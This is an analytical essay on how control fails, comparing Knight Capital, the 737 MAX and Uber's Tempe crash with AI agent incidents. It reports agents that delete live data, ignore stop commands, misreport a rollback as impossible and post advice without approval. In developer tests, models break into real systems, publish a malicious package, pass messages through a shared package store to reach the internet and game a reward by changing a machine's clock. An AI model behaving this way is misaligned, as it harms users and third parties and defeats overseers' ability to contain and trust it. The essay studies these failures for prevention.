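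The servers ran a program called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An older SMARS function, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of SMARS, which left Power Peg with nothing to make it stop. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change. The latent fault did no harm for seven years.

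The 2012 update prepared SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight's programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. The flag would start the new function on updated servers but would still start Power Peg on any server without the update. Knight installed the update in stages from 27 July, and the technician missed the eighth server. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

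At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing a group of employees about some early orders. The emails mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled", which might have led a reader to wonder why a function Knight had abandoned nine years earlier was producing errors. The system had sent 97 of these emails by the time the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

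When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg and kept sending orders to the exchanges long after it had filled the customers' requests. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that those requests were complete, but the information never reached SMARS.

Senior staff saw almost at once that a large position was building up in an internal account called the 33 Account. The account had a $2 million limit, but their monitoring screen did not show this limit. The screen also gave no automatic alerts, could not block orders, and fell behind when trading was heavy, so some of its figures were wrong. Because the account held shares from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new shares were coming from.

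At some point in the next 45 minutes (the SEC does not give the time), Knight's technology team tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Reverting is a natural response to a bad update, but orders with the flag were still arriving, and they now started Power Peg on those servers too.

By about 10:15, Knight had stopped the orders. While processing 212 customer orders, SMARS had made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 1,500 a second. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It eventually lost roughly $10 million for every minute of the malfunction.

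The instruction was the first part of control to fail, because the eighth server was running code that Knight had meant to delete. The SEC found that a check by a second person could have revealed the missed server, and that a procedure for monitoring the emails could also have prevented the accident. Both remedies take little effort but, unlike an automatic limit, they depend on somebody noticing a problem. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. If Knight had connected the 33 Account's limit to the order system, SMARS would have stopped within about a second at that rate, and in under a minute and a half even if the positions had at first grown a hundred times more slowly.

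Knight's staff also tried to diagnose the fault while the system kept trading, and they had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it. Stopping a system takes much less time than diagnosing its fault, so it makes sense to stop it first.

Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used leftover test data to produce live price quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Its compliance reviews had a similar weakness. Staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned.

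The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls. This was the first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the markets. The rule had been in force for a year when the accident happened, and Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate in March 2012 believing that the firm complied.

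### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people within five months. In both, a faulty sensor triggered an automatic function that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The function, called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), was new to the 737. It used the reading from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

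*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces both accidents. On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air jet. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS began forcing the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the control MCAS was moving. They landed safely.

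The captain listed several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while they tried to raise it. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

On 10 March 2019 the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines jet with no known technical problems. Its left sensor began giving false readings after a normal take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within six minutes, killing all 157 on board. The committee's staff relied on Ethiopia's interim report for this crash.

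The first problem was inaccurate information, because MCAS was responding to a dangerous angle that did not exist. The Lion Air pilots could have intervened, as the previous flight had shown, but they had to realise that they needed to while several confusing alarms were going off. The House committee staff found that Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS and had rejected an indicator light for it. An alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work. The Lion Air captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s, but a pilot could fly older models for years without encountering MCAS.

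The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, examined Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would recognise and correct a fault. The congressional staff called Boeing's assumptions about pilots' responses faulty. A safeguard that depends on a person's reaction time can fail if its designers underestimate that time, and a crew that does not know what is causing the problem will usually need longer to respond.

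A fuller log entry might have saved the second Lion Air crew, but it could not have helped the Ethiopian crew, whose aircraft had shown no earlier symptoms. Comparing the two sensors could have prevented both crashes, and Boeing later added this check. It announced that MCAS would turn on only if the sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would never command more than pilots could override with the control column. Boeing also revised its manuals and pilot training.

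After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive, but airlines kept flying the 737 MAX until the second. Regulators then grounded it, and the order was still in force a year later, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation* (2020). Boeing promised that its software changes would stop such conditions "from ever happening again", though this is the manufacturer's own claim. Boeing and the FAA had also suggested that the original certification complied with the regulations. If so, an aircraft can pass every required check and still have a fatal flaw.

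### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had a safety driver at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The driver's phone was streaming a television show. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

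| Seconds before impact | Uber's driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | It detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle. | She has just looked down towards her phone. |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | It switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and discards the record of her movement at each change. | She is still looking down. |
| 1.2 | It predicts a collision and starts a one-second delay before any emergency braking. | She is about to look up. |
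| 0.2 | It sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually. | She is looking at the road. |
| 0.02 | It hands over control. | She turns the wheel. |

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The system gave the driver no warning when the delay began. When the delay ended, the system was still not allowed to brake hard, because hard braking could no longer prevent the collision and Uber had not designed it to brake just to reduce the impact.

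The human check failed first that night. The driver had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down, once for more than 26 seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and begin to respond. It called the driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the reduced checking of an automated system by people who have come to rely on it. The driver had already completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber banned phones at the wheel, so watching a show on her phone was also a violation in Reason's sense. The two explanations are compatible, because it is easier to break a rule about attention when paying attention rarely seems to matter.

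Uber had made several decisions that left the driver as almost the only safeguard. It switched off Volvo's own emergency braking in autonomous mode, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. It also removed the second employee from each car about five months before the crash, after a new tablet had made it easier to record events. Yet Uber did little to check that the driver was watching.

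The cars had cameras that faced the driver, but supervisors seldom reviewed the video unless somebody had reported a problem. Even so, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Catching that many with so little checking suggests that the Tempe driver was not unusual. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her recordings.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It listed three contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, probably while impaired by drugs.

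Volvo simulated the crash with its own braking system switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car missed her in 17 of them, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so a real car might have missed her less often. A separate British test with a dummy also found that the standard car could avoid the collision or greatly reduce the impact speed.

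Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it resumed, it had removed the braking delay, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and put a second employee back in the car. A new camera alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber limited its tests to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. The NTSB recommended that federal regulators require safety assessments from companies testing self-driving cars, and that Arizona review each company's plans before allowing tests. The NTSB criticised Arizona for still having no review process 20 months after the crash.

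### What investigators can and cannot establish

Investigators' findings are most reliable on the order of events, especially where equipment recorded them. The Uber driver said her personal phone had been in her purse and she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data and the streaming company's records contradicted her. In the Lion Air case, investigators rejected photographs that were supposed to document work on the sensor because they showed a different aircraft.

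Investigations give less certain answers about what would have prevented an accident. Volvo could test its braking system in a simulation, but the SEC only reasoned, plausibly, that a second technician could have spotted the missed server. The second technician could have missed it too. An investigation's purpose also affects what investigators look for. The SEC was enforcing a rule about controls, so it focused on missing controls. KNKT investigates only to improve safety, and warns that its reports may be misleading if people use them for anything else.

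Investigating one accident reveals very little about how often such accidents happen. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, with one death. A standard 95% confidence interval for the death rate runs from about one in 9,000 trips to one in 2 million. Even that range is misleading, because investigators singled out this route only after someone had died on it. Uber's earlier record was not much help either. Over 18 months, its cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car.

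### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

The comparison with today's AI agents works best for mistakes in how people run the machine, because these don't depend on how the machine makes its decisions. A technician can update an agent's permissions on seven servers and forget the eighth. An employee can restart an agent to fix its odd behaviour and not mention the restart in the handover notes, much as the Lion Air captain didn't mention the switches. A company can drop its second reviewer because a new tool has made reviewing easier.

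Developers often respond to a bad update by restoring the previous version, as Knight did in its attempted repair. An older version of an agent may have instructions or permissions that no longer suit the systems around it. Disconnecting the agent first would give staff time to check for this.

The comparison with AI agents is weaker on the range of actions each system can take. SMARS could only send orders, MCAS could only move one part of the tail, and Uber's software could drive only on routes that Uber had mapped. SMARS could do no more harm once Knight disconnected it. An agent that can write and run code can act in many more ways, and, as at the mail-order company, pausing it may not stop its scripts. The agents that broke into Hugging Face got past network restrictions, which Power Peg could not have done.

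Many agents, however, are easier to stop safely than these systems. A pilot cannot pause an aircraft in the air, and the Tempe driver had at most a few seconds to react. An agent that is sorting invoices can usually wait an hour while someone investigates, if it can finish or undo the step it has started.

It is also harder to confirm that a repair to an AI agent has worked. Uber could simulate the Tempe crash with its new software and see the car brake more than four seconds before the original impact. An AI agent may take different steps each time it gets the same task, so one successful rerun proves little. If an agent makes a dangerous mistake in one run out of 100, a single rerun has a 99% chance of going well even if the developers fixed nothing. They would need about 300 clean runs in a row to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%, and that result would apply only to conditions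 like those of the test.

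## Failures of AI agents and chatbots in everyday use

When an AI agent fails in ordinary use, outsiders seldom get a record as detailed as the NTSB's second-by-second reconstruction of the Tempe crash. Most accounts come from the user who had the accident, the company behind the system, or reporters with anonymous sources. Several of these accounts still show which part of control failed and what would have limited the damage.

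### A written limit at Replit

In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent belonged to Replit, whose customers build software by describing it in ordinary language. The customer was Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a business for software entrepreneurs. He had spent eight days building a prototype on top of a database of contacts. On the ninth day, according to Huang (2026) in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives. It also made up 4,000 users.

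Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent to leave the code alone, including eleven warnings in capital letters by SaaStr's count. These warnings were almost his only protection, because the agent could reach the live database during development work. SaaStr admits it never thought the preview and development versions of the app would share a database. In Reason's terms this was a mistake, because Lemkin's team misunderstood the system, though it was one a customer could easily make.

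Lemkin then asked whether he could recover the data through a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state. The agent replied that this was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. In a later post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked. Replit had already documented that rollbacks include database changes, as The Stack pointed out. If Lemkin had accepted the false answer and given up, it might have done more lasting harm than the deletion.

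Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and did not blame the customer. Fortune (2025) lists the company's changes: automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollbacks, and a planning-only mode that lets users discuss changes with the agent without risking live code.

The separation matters most because written instructions and enforced permissions work differently. An instruction is part of the text that the model reads, and it makes some actions less likely. If an agent follows an instruction on 99.9% of the occasions when it could break it, and those occasions are independent, the chance of at least one breach in 1,000 occasions is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A permission is enforced outside the model, so a database will reject a deletion command from a read-only account, whatever led the agent to issue it.

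Permissions still depend on the people who set them. Replit's current documentation warns that an app may use a different database if the user has added a connection to one, and suggests asking the agent which database the code reads. Lemkin's experience suggests that it would be safer to check the connection directly. But a person can at least inspect a permission before the agent starts work and test whether a forbidden command fails, whereas nobody can check in the same way whether a model will obey instructions.

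### An instruction lost from an agent's memory

Lemkin's agent did not follow instructions it had received. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave an agent an instruction that later disappeared. She was using her phone to message OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a Mac mini. She asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

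Yue's screenshots are the best record of what followed, and the programmer Willison (2026) describes them on his blog along with her posts. The agent was running commands to delete old email in bulk. Yue asked what it was doing at 6:00 p.m., told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and typed "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, and one of its commands included a comment about looping until everything old was gone. Yue wrote that she had to run to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb", and she ended the program there by hand.

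TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while Fortune (2026) reports that it deleted Yue's entire inbox. In the posts that Willison reproduces, Yue does not say whether she got the messages back. She may well have, because the agent labeled the operation "trash", and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days.

Yue blamed context compaction. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent's window holds the user's instructions, the model's earlier replies and everything its tools return, including the text of any emails it reads. When the window is nearly full, the agent's software compacts the conversation by having a model summarise the older part and replacing that part with the summary.

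A small test would miss the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that the context window holds 200,000 tokens and an average email takes up 300. A test inbox of 100 emails needs only 30,000 tokens, so the original instruction stays in the window. An inbox of 5,000 emails needs 1.5 million, so an agent that reads all of them will have to compact the conversation about seven times, and it could lose the instruction each time it writes a summary.

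A safety instruction is probably at particular risk. It may be only a dozen words long, and users tend to give it at the start, so it is among the first text to be summarized. A summary written to help an agent continue its task also tends to keep details relevant to the next step, such as which senders look unimportant. It may omit "wait for my approval", which applies to a step the agent has not reached. If the summary records only that the user wants old mail cleared out, mass deletion is a fairly reasonable way to continue. The user may also get no warning that instructions have been lost. TechBriefly mentions OpenClaw users who complained of losing days of context to compaction without notice.

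Yue's agent had worked well for weeks on her test inbox, but this was good evidence only for small inboxes. She called trusting it with her real inbox a "rookie mistake". Afterwards, the agent saved a rule in its memory against bulk email operations without approval. If OpenClaw rereads such rules after every compaction, this one should last longer than her original instruction did, but the agent could still fail to follow it. A login that let the agent read mail but not delete it would have protected the messages regardless of what the summary left out.

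The failed stop command is harder to explain. 3DTested reports that readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a message consisting only of the word "stop". If they were right, none of her four messages matched it, and the software may have treated them as ordinary conversation. She would then have had a working stop command without knowing its exact form, which is hard to learn four minutes into an emergency. Designers could make the agent halt at any message that contains the word. It would sometimes pause unnecessarily, but that does little harm when the agent is sorting email.

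### Excess permission at Amazon

In December 2025 an outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The outage lasted 13 hours, according to a Reuters summary of a Financial Times investigation. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Financial Times cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that Amazon's AI tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and that no second person had to review their changes.

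Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the outage to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (the set of permissions a person or program takes on for a job). It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon wrote that the outage affected one service in one of 39 regions and that no customer enquired about it. It also called the Financial Times's claim of a second outage involving AI tools entirely false. A spokesperson, quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users configure what it may do.

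The two competing accounts of the December outage are more compatible than they appear. Amazon explains why the agent was able to do the damage, while the Financial Times describes what the agent did, including a deletion that Amazon's post does not mention. A careful engineer might hold a role with too many permissions for years and never delete anything important, but an agent that treats deleting and rebuilding a system as a normal repair will expose the fault sooner. The error could therefore have occurred with any tool, but an accident was probably more likely with some tools than with others.

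Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the configuration. Its remedy is still sensible, because a narrower role would have prevented the outage whether a person or a model made the bad decision. Amazon also made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, but this protection is weaker because reviewers who approve many requests may stop reading them closely.

Amazon may also have had wider trouble with AI-written changes. Futurism reports that Amazon's leaders acknowledged in a March 2026 meeting that "gen-AI assisted changes" were disrupting the company's main shopping business, and promised closer oversight.

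### Wrong advice at Meta

An agent can contribute to an accident without having access to the system that fails. In March 2026 a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer had an in-house AI agent analyse it. According to Futurism, which drew on reports by The Information and The Verge, the agent posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed its wrong advice, and for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data that they were not authorised to view. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, SEV1. A spokesperson said nobody had mishandled user data.

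The spokesperson blamed the person who followed the advice, saying that a label in the thread showed the answer came from a bot, that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response", and that more checking would have avoided the problem. This may all be true, but posting the answer was itself an action, and nobody had approved it. If the agent had only been able to show a draft to the engineer using it, the engineer might have caught the error before a colleague relied on it.

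How much the AI mattered here is unclear. A confident wrong answer from a human expert might have had the same result, and the published accounts do not explain why the employee believed this one. A label identifying the author of an answer is of limited help, because the reader still has to find the error. Tighter limits on the agent's access to data would not have helped, because the employee made the change with a person's permissions rather than the agent's. A barrier at the point of change might have worked, such as an access-control system that requires a second approval before anyone opens sensitive records to a large group.

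### A loop with no limit

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, describes an accounting agent that ran up a bill of about $50,000 with no attacker involved. The agent made more than 15,000 expensive calls to outside software in less than an hour and disrupted live business transactions, according to Help Net Security's summary of the case, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026).

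*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes more of the sequence, which it attributes to the same report. A global financial-services company had set up the agent to resolve anomalies in its ledger and let it read and change the billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted null value, which is a marker that a database uses for missing data. The tool that should have formatted the record failed, and the agent kept trying to force a correction.

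Engineers say that a system fails closed if it stops when something goes wrong, and fails open if it carries on. An electronic door that locks when the power goes out fails closed, and one that unlocks fails open. Neither is always right, since a door that locks could trap people in a burning building. The choice is easier for an accounting agent, because one unresolved record can usually wait until morning. The agent should have put the record aside and called a person.

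The company could also have capped spending. Judging by the figures, the agent made at least 250 calls a minute at about $3.30 each, or more than $800 a minute. A limit of 200 calls, which Churchill uses as an illustration, would have ended the run in under a minute, after roughly $670 of spending. A daily billing alert would have arrived after the money was gone. The cap has to be higher than the agent's legitimate spending in its busiest hour, or it will halt useful work at the end of every month. A cap also doesn't stop the agent from making bad entries before reaching it. To address those, Churchill recommends that agents propose corrections and that a person or a second check apply them.

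Churchill's company runs its own agents and writes about how to control them, so he has some stake in the lesson he draws. His claim that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught this fault is also too strong. Testers often feed damaged records to a program, and a few hours of that might have revealed the loop. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) had already warned bankers in December 2025 that an agent caught in a loop could bring cloud bills "into six figures".

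### A faulty update to Grok

On 8 July 2025, Grok, a chatbot that answers users publicly on the social network X, began posting antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. Its developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, apologised and blamed a malfunction. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said that a recent update had introduced "deprecated code" (old code that developers no longer intend to use), which made Grok susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones. In the statement, which LatestLY reproduces, xAI said that the update was separate from the underlying language model and that the code had been live for 16 hours. The company also said that the update had given Grok unintended instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending the politically correct.

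xAI froze Grok's account on X that evening, although people could still use the chatbot privately, as Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* notes. It then removed the code, restructured the system and promised to publish the bot's new instructions. On this account the failure closely resembles the one at Knight Capital, where an update also brought abandoned code back to life.

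In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, PolitiFact fact-checker Czopek (2025) offers a different explanation. She found that over the 4 July weekend xAI had changed Grok's published instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". She thought these instructions, Grok's training and the material it draws on had all probably contributed. If so, some of the behaviour resulted from a deliberate decision rather than a malfunction.

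The timing partly supports xAI's account, because the worst posts came a few days after the weekend change, which suggests that something else had changed by then. But the two causes could easily have worked together, since a chatbot instructed to be politically incorrect may be more likely to echo extremist posts. Outsiders cannot rerun the faulty version to check, and xAI has a strong incentive to blame old code rather than its own editorial choices.

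### The cases compared by the five parts of control

Most of the six cases involved more than one failure.

| Part of control | How it failed |
|---|---|
| Correct instruction | Compaction removed Yue's instruction to wait. xAI's update gave Grok instructions that the company says it did not intend. |
| Accurate information | Replit's agent wrongly replied that a rollback was impossible. Meta's agent posted wrong technical advice. |
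| Sound judgement | A Meta employee acted on that advice without enough checking. Yue trusted an agent with her real inbox after a much smaller test. |
| Means of intervention | OpenClaw carried on through Yue's messages. The accounting agent had no ceiling that would stop it automatically. |
| Containment | Lemkin's agent, Yue's agent, Kiro and the accounting agent all had enough access to damage live data or systems. |

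Four of the cases were failures of containment. In each, an ordinary precaution that doesn't depend on making models more obedient would have prevented or greatly reduced the harm: a separate database, a read-only login, a narrower role, or a cap on calls combined with no direct write access.

Huang argues that the real problem is that users approve a task and software checks individual operations, but nobody approves the outcome, where the harm builds up. Someone reading a log might see 47 approved steps and be unable to tell where they were leading. This fairly describes some risks, such as an agent that gradually rewrites a customer list through hundreds of harmless-looking edits. It fits the Replit case less well, because a simple permission can block an agent from deleting the contents of a live database, and Replit's repair did roughly that. Companies should probably fix such permissions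 before they try to build software that evaluates whole outcomes.

People regained control in all six cases. It took minutes for Yue, less than an hour for the accounting company, almost two hours at Meta and, if the reports are right, 13 hours at AWS and 16 at xAI. These cases are all Deviations on the scale Stix and colleagues use. Yue's is the clearest example of lost control because a timed record shows a person trying and failing to stop a running agent. The published accounts of the AWS and accounting cases do not establish whether anyone tried to intervene before the damage was done.

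### What the reports leave uncertain

A case can have many articles written about it but few witnesses. GeekWire noted that many outlets picked up the Financial Times story about AWS. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, lists several of these articles in one entry with Amazon's rebuttal, but the articles add little independent evidence. In March 2026, Futurism stated as fact that Amazon's coding tool had caused at least two outages, though Amazon had denied one of them a month earlier. Similarly, nearly everything published about Yue's inbox is based on her own posts.

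Errors also persist in official-looking records. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, classifies the case as "permanent data loss". Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* also describes a deletion without rollback. Lemkin had posted that the rollback worked, so a researcher who counted permanent losses from such entries would wrongly include this case.

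An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence too. According to Tom's Hardware, Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and scored the disaster at 95 out of 100. SaaStr also repeated the word "panicked". A model asked why it did something will produce a plausible answer whether or not that answer matches what happened inside the model, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback. Both Huang and the OECD entry say that it made up data to cover the damage, but coding agents also generate sample data to fill empty tables, and nobody has published evidence that shows why this one did it.

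Which accidents people hear about also depends partly on who was involved. Lemkin had a large following, and Yue's job made her story newsworthy. A bookkeeper whose agent deletes the wrong folder will probably restore it and tell no one. Only systematic counts could show how common such failures are, and even those would miss unreported ones.

Companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the exact instruction the agent received, its permissions, the commands it ran and the time of each attempt to stop it. Yue's posts and screenshots include most of these details about a deleted inbox. Amazon and Meta have published much less, although they have access to far better records.

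## Mistakes in AI developers' own testing and training

AI developers have much better records of their own accidents than a customer with a few screenshots does, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed accounts of some of these accidents. Most of the systems were being tested or trained, often with safeguards off. When developers want to find out how much harm a model could do, they remove the filters that would block dangerous actions in a product and rely on containment to keep the test safe. The cases therefore show how controls fail, but not how often finished products fail.

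### An open connection in Anthropic's tests

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the breaches to a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that builds and helps run such tests.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and must break into another machine on the network to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Anthropic's prompt told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet, and neither company knew. The prompt also set no limits on where to look for the flag.

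Anthropic had switched off the monitoring and misuse filters it uses in its products, although the models kept their safety training. The earliest breaches happened in April. Nobody noticed them until late July, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the search and had identified all three incidents by the second. The incidents came from six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, and four of the six hit the same organisation. Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

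This looks like a common-cause failure, because one false belief weakened several safeguards together. Both companies thought the machines were offline, so nobody closed the connection, the prompt gave the models false information, and staff had little reason to look for outside traffic in the network logs. Anthropic lists checks that could have helped: testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs during the tests, and reading more of the transcripts afterwards. The simplest check would have been to try loading an outside web page from each test machine and cancel the run if the page appeared. This could have revealed the open connection on these machines, although a page failing to load would not prove that a machine was sealed.

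Anthropic also thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly listed which systems they could attack. That may be true, but an agent can break a written limit, as one did at Replit. Closing the internet connection would have kept the models offline whatever they tried.

### How three models responded to signs that the targets were real

Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious breach. Its target was meant to be a fictional company, but the company's name happened to match a real web address. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one online and broke in. It took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It continued in all four runs despite writing in its reasoning that the system was real. In two of them, it wrote that the real company must be part of the exercise. The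 Hindustan Times reports that it also deleted records.

Claude Mythos 5 came across fictional setup instructions that told employees to install a package from PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package didn't exist, so the model wrote a malicious one with the same name and published it. It needed an email address to open an account, and first tried to get a phone number so that it could sign up for one. It tried to raise money to pay for a number and failed, but then found an email provider that would accept it.

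Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the internet were real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the machines was 2026. The year was correct, but a model's training data ends some time before people use the model, so a true date can look wrong to it. Mythos 5 published the package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

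When the third model, an internal research model, could not reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the machine it had entered belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that this target was real, and stopped without prompting.

Only the newest model, a research model, stopped, and it did so only after it had broken in. Anthropic says this is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. The pattern is weak evidence because each model had a different scenario, and two of the three had only one run each. The clues also differed, and a model can explain away an odd date more easily than a cloud account that belongs to strangers. To compare the models properly, Anthropic would have to run all three many times on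 the same scenario, with the same clue at the same point.

By September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. According to the Hindustan Times, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered a third party's system and read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed. If that is right, the model had no working way to stop. Test designers tend to think about how staff can halt a run, but the model also needs an acceptable way to end it.

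### Missed warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The trouble at OpenAI built up over two months, and staff saw parts of it several times. According to OpenAI's technical report on the breach of Hugging Face, the company's agents worked in isolated environments, many of them without internet access. They could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own network and that was connected to the internet. Many agents used the same Artifactory login, which was convenient but also let one agent leave a file where others would find it.

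Some of the agents' tasks were impossible by accident. On 8 May 2026, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. It spent a long time looking for a workaround and tried to get online through Artifactory, a package store. On 12 May, another agent needed a missing protein database file and left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and Artifactory became a place for agents to exchange messages. By 26 May, agents had used Artifactory to reach the internet.

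The faulty tasks also affected what the model learned. In one, an agent had to set the update time shown on a test website's post, but the page had no control for doing so. The agent took over the machine, changed its time, and received the reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased over part of a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the breach. The model had also trained during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were open. Repairing Artifactory could close that route but could not undo what the model had learned.

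The table follows what people at OpenAI saw and did.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. | The agents' work continued. |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and found the message board. | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. |
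| 5 July | Artifactory had broken down under heavy use by agents. Responders found that an intruder had administrator access. | They took it offline, removed the shared login and rebuilt it. |
| 7 July | The rebuilt Artifactory was running. | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before. | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. |
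| 19 July | The security tool raised an alert about unusual activity connected with Artifactory. | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. |

The decision on 27 June to let the test run seems to have been the most damaging. The responders had correctly identified both the test and the message board two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Their reasons are unclear, but scanning a network looks normal in a test of hacking skills, so they may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working as intended. If so, the decision was a mistake in Reason's terms, and a clearer alert might not have prevented it. Pausing the test would have lost some computing time and caused a delay, so it made sense, as at Knight Capital, to stop first and diagnose later.

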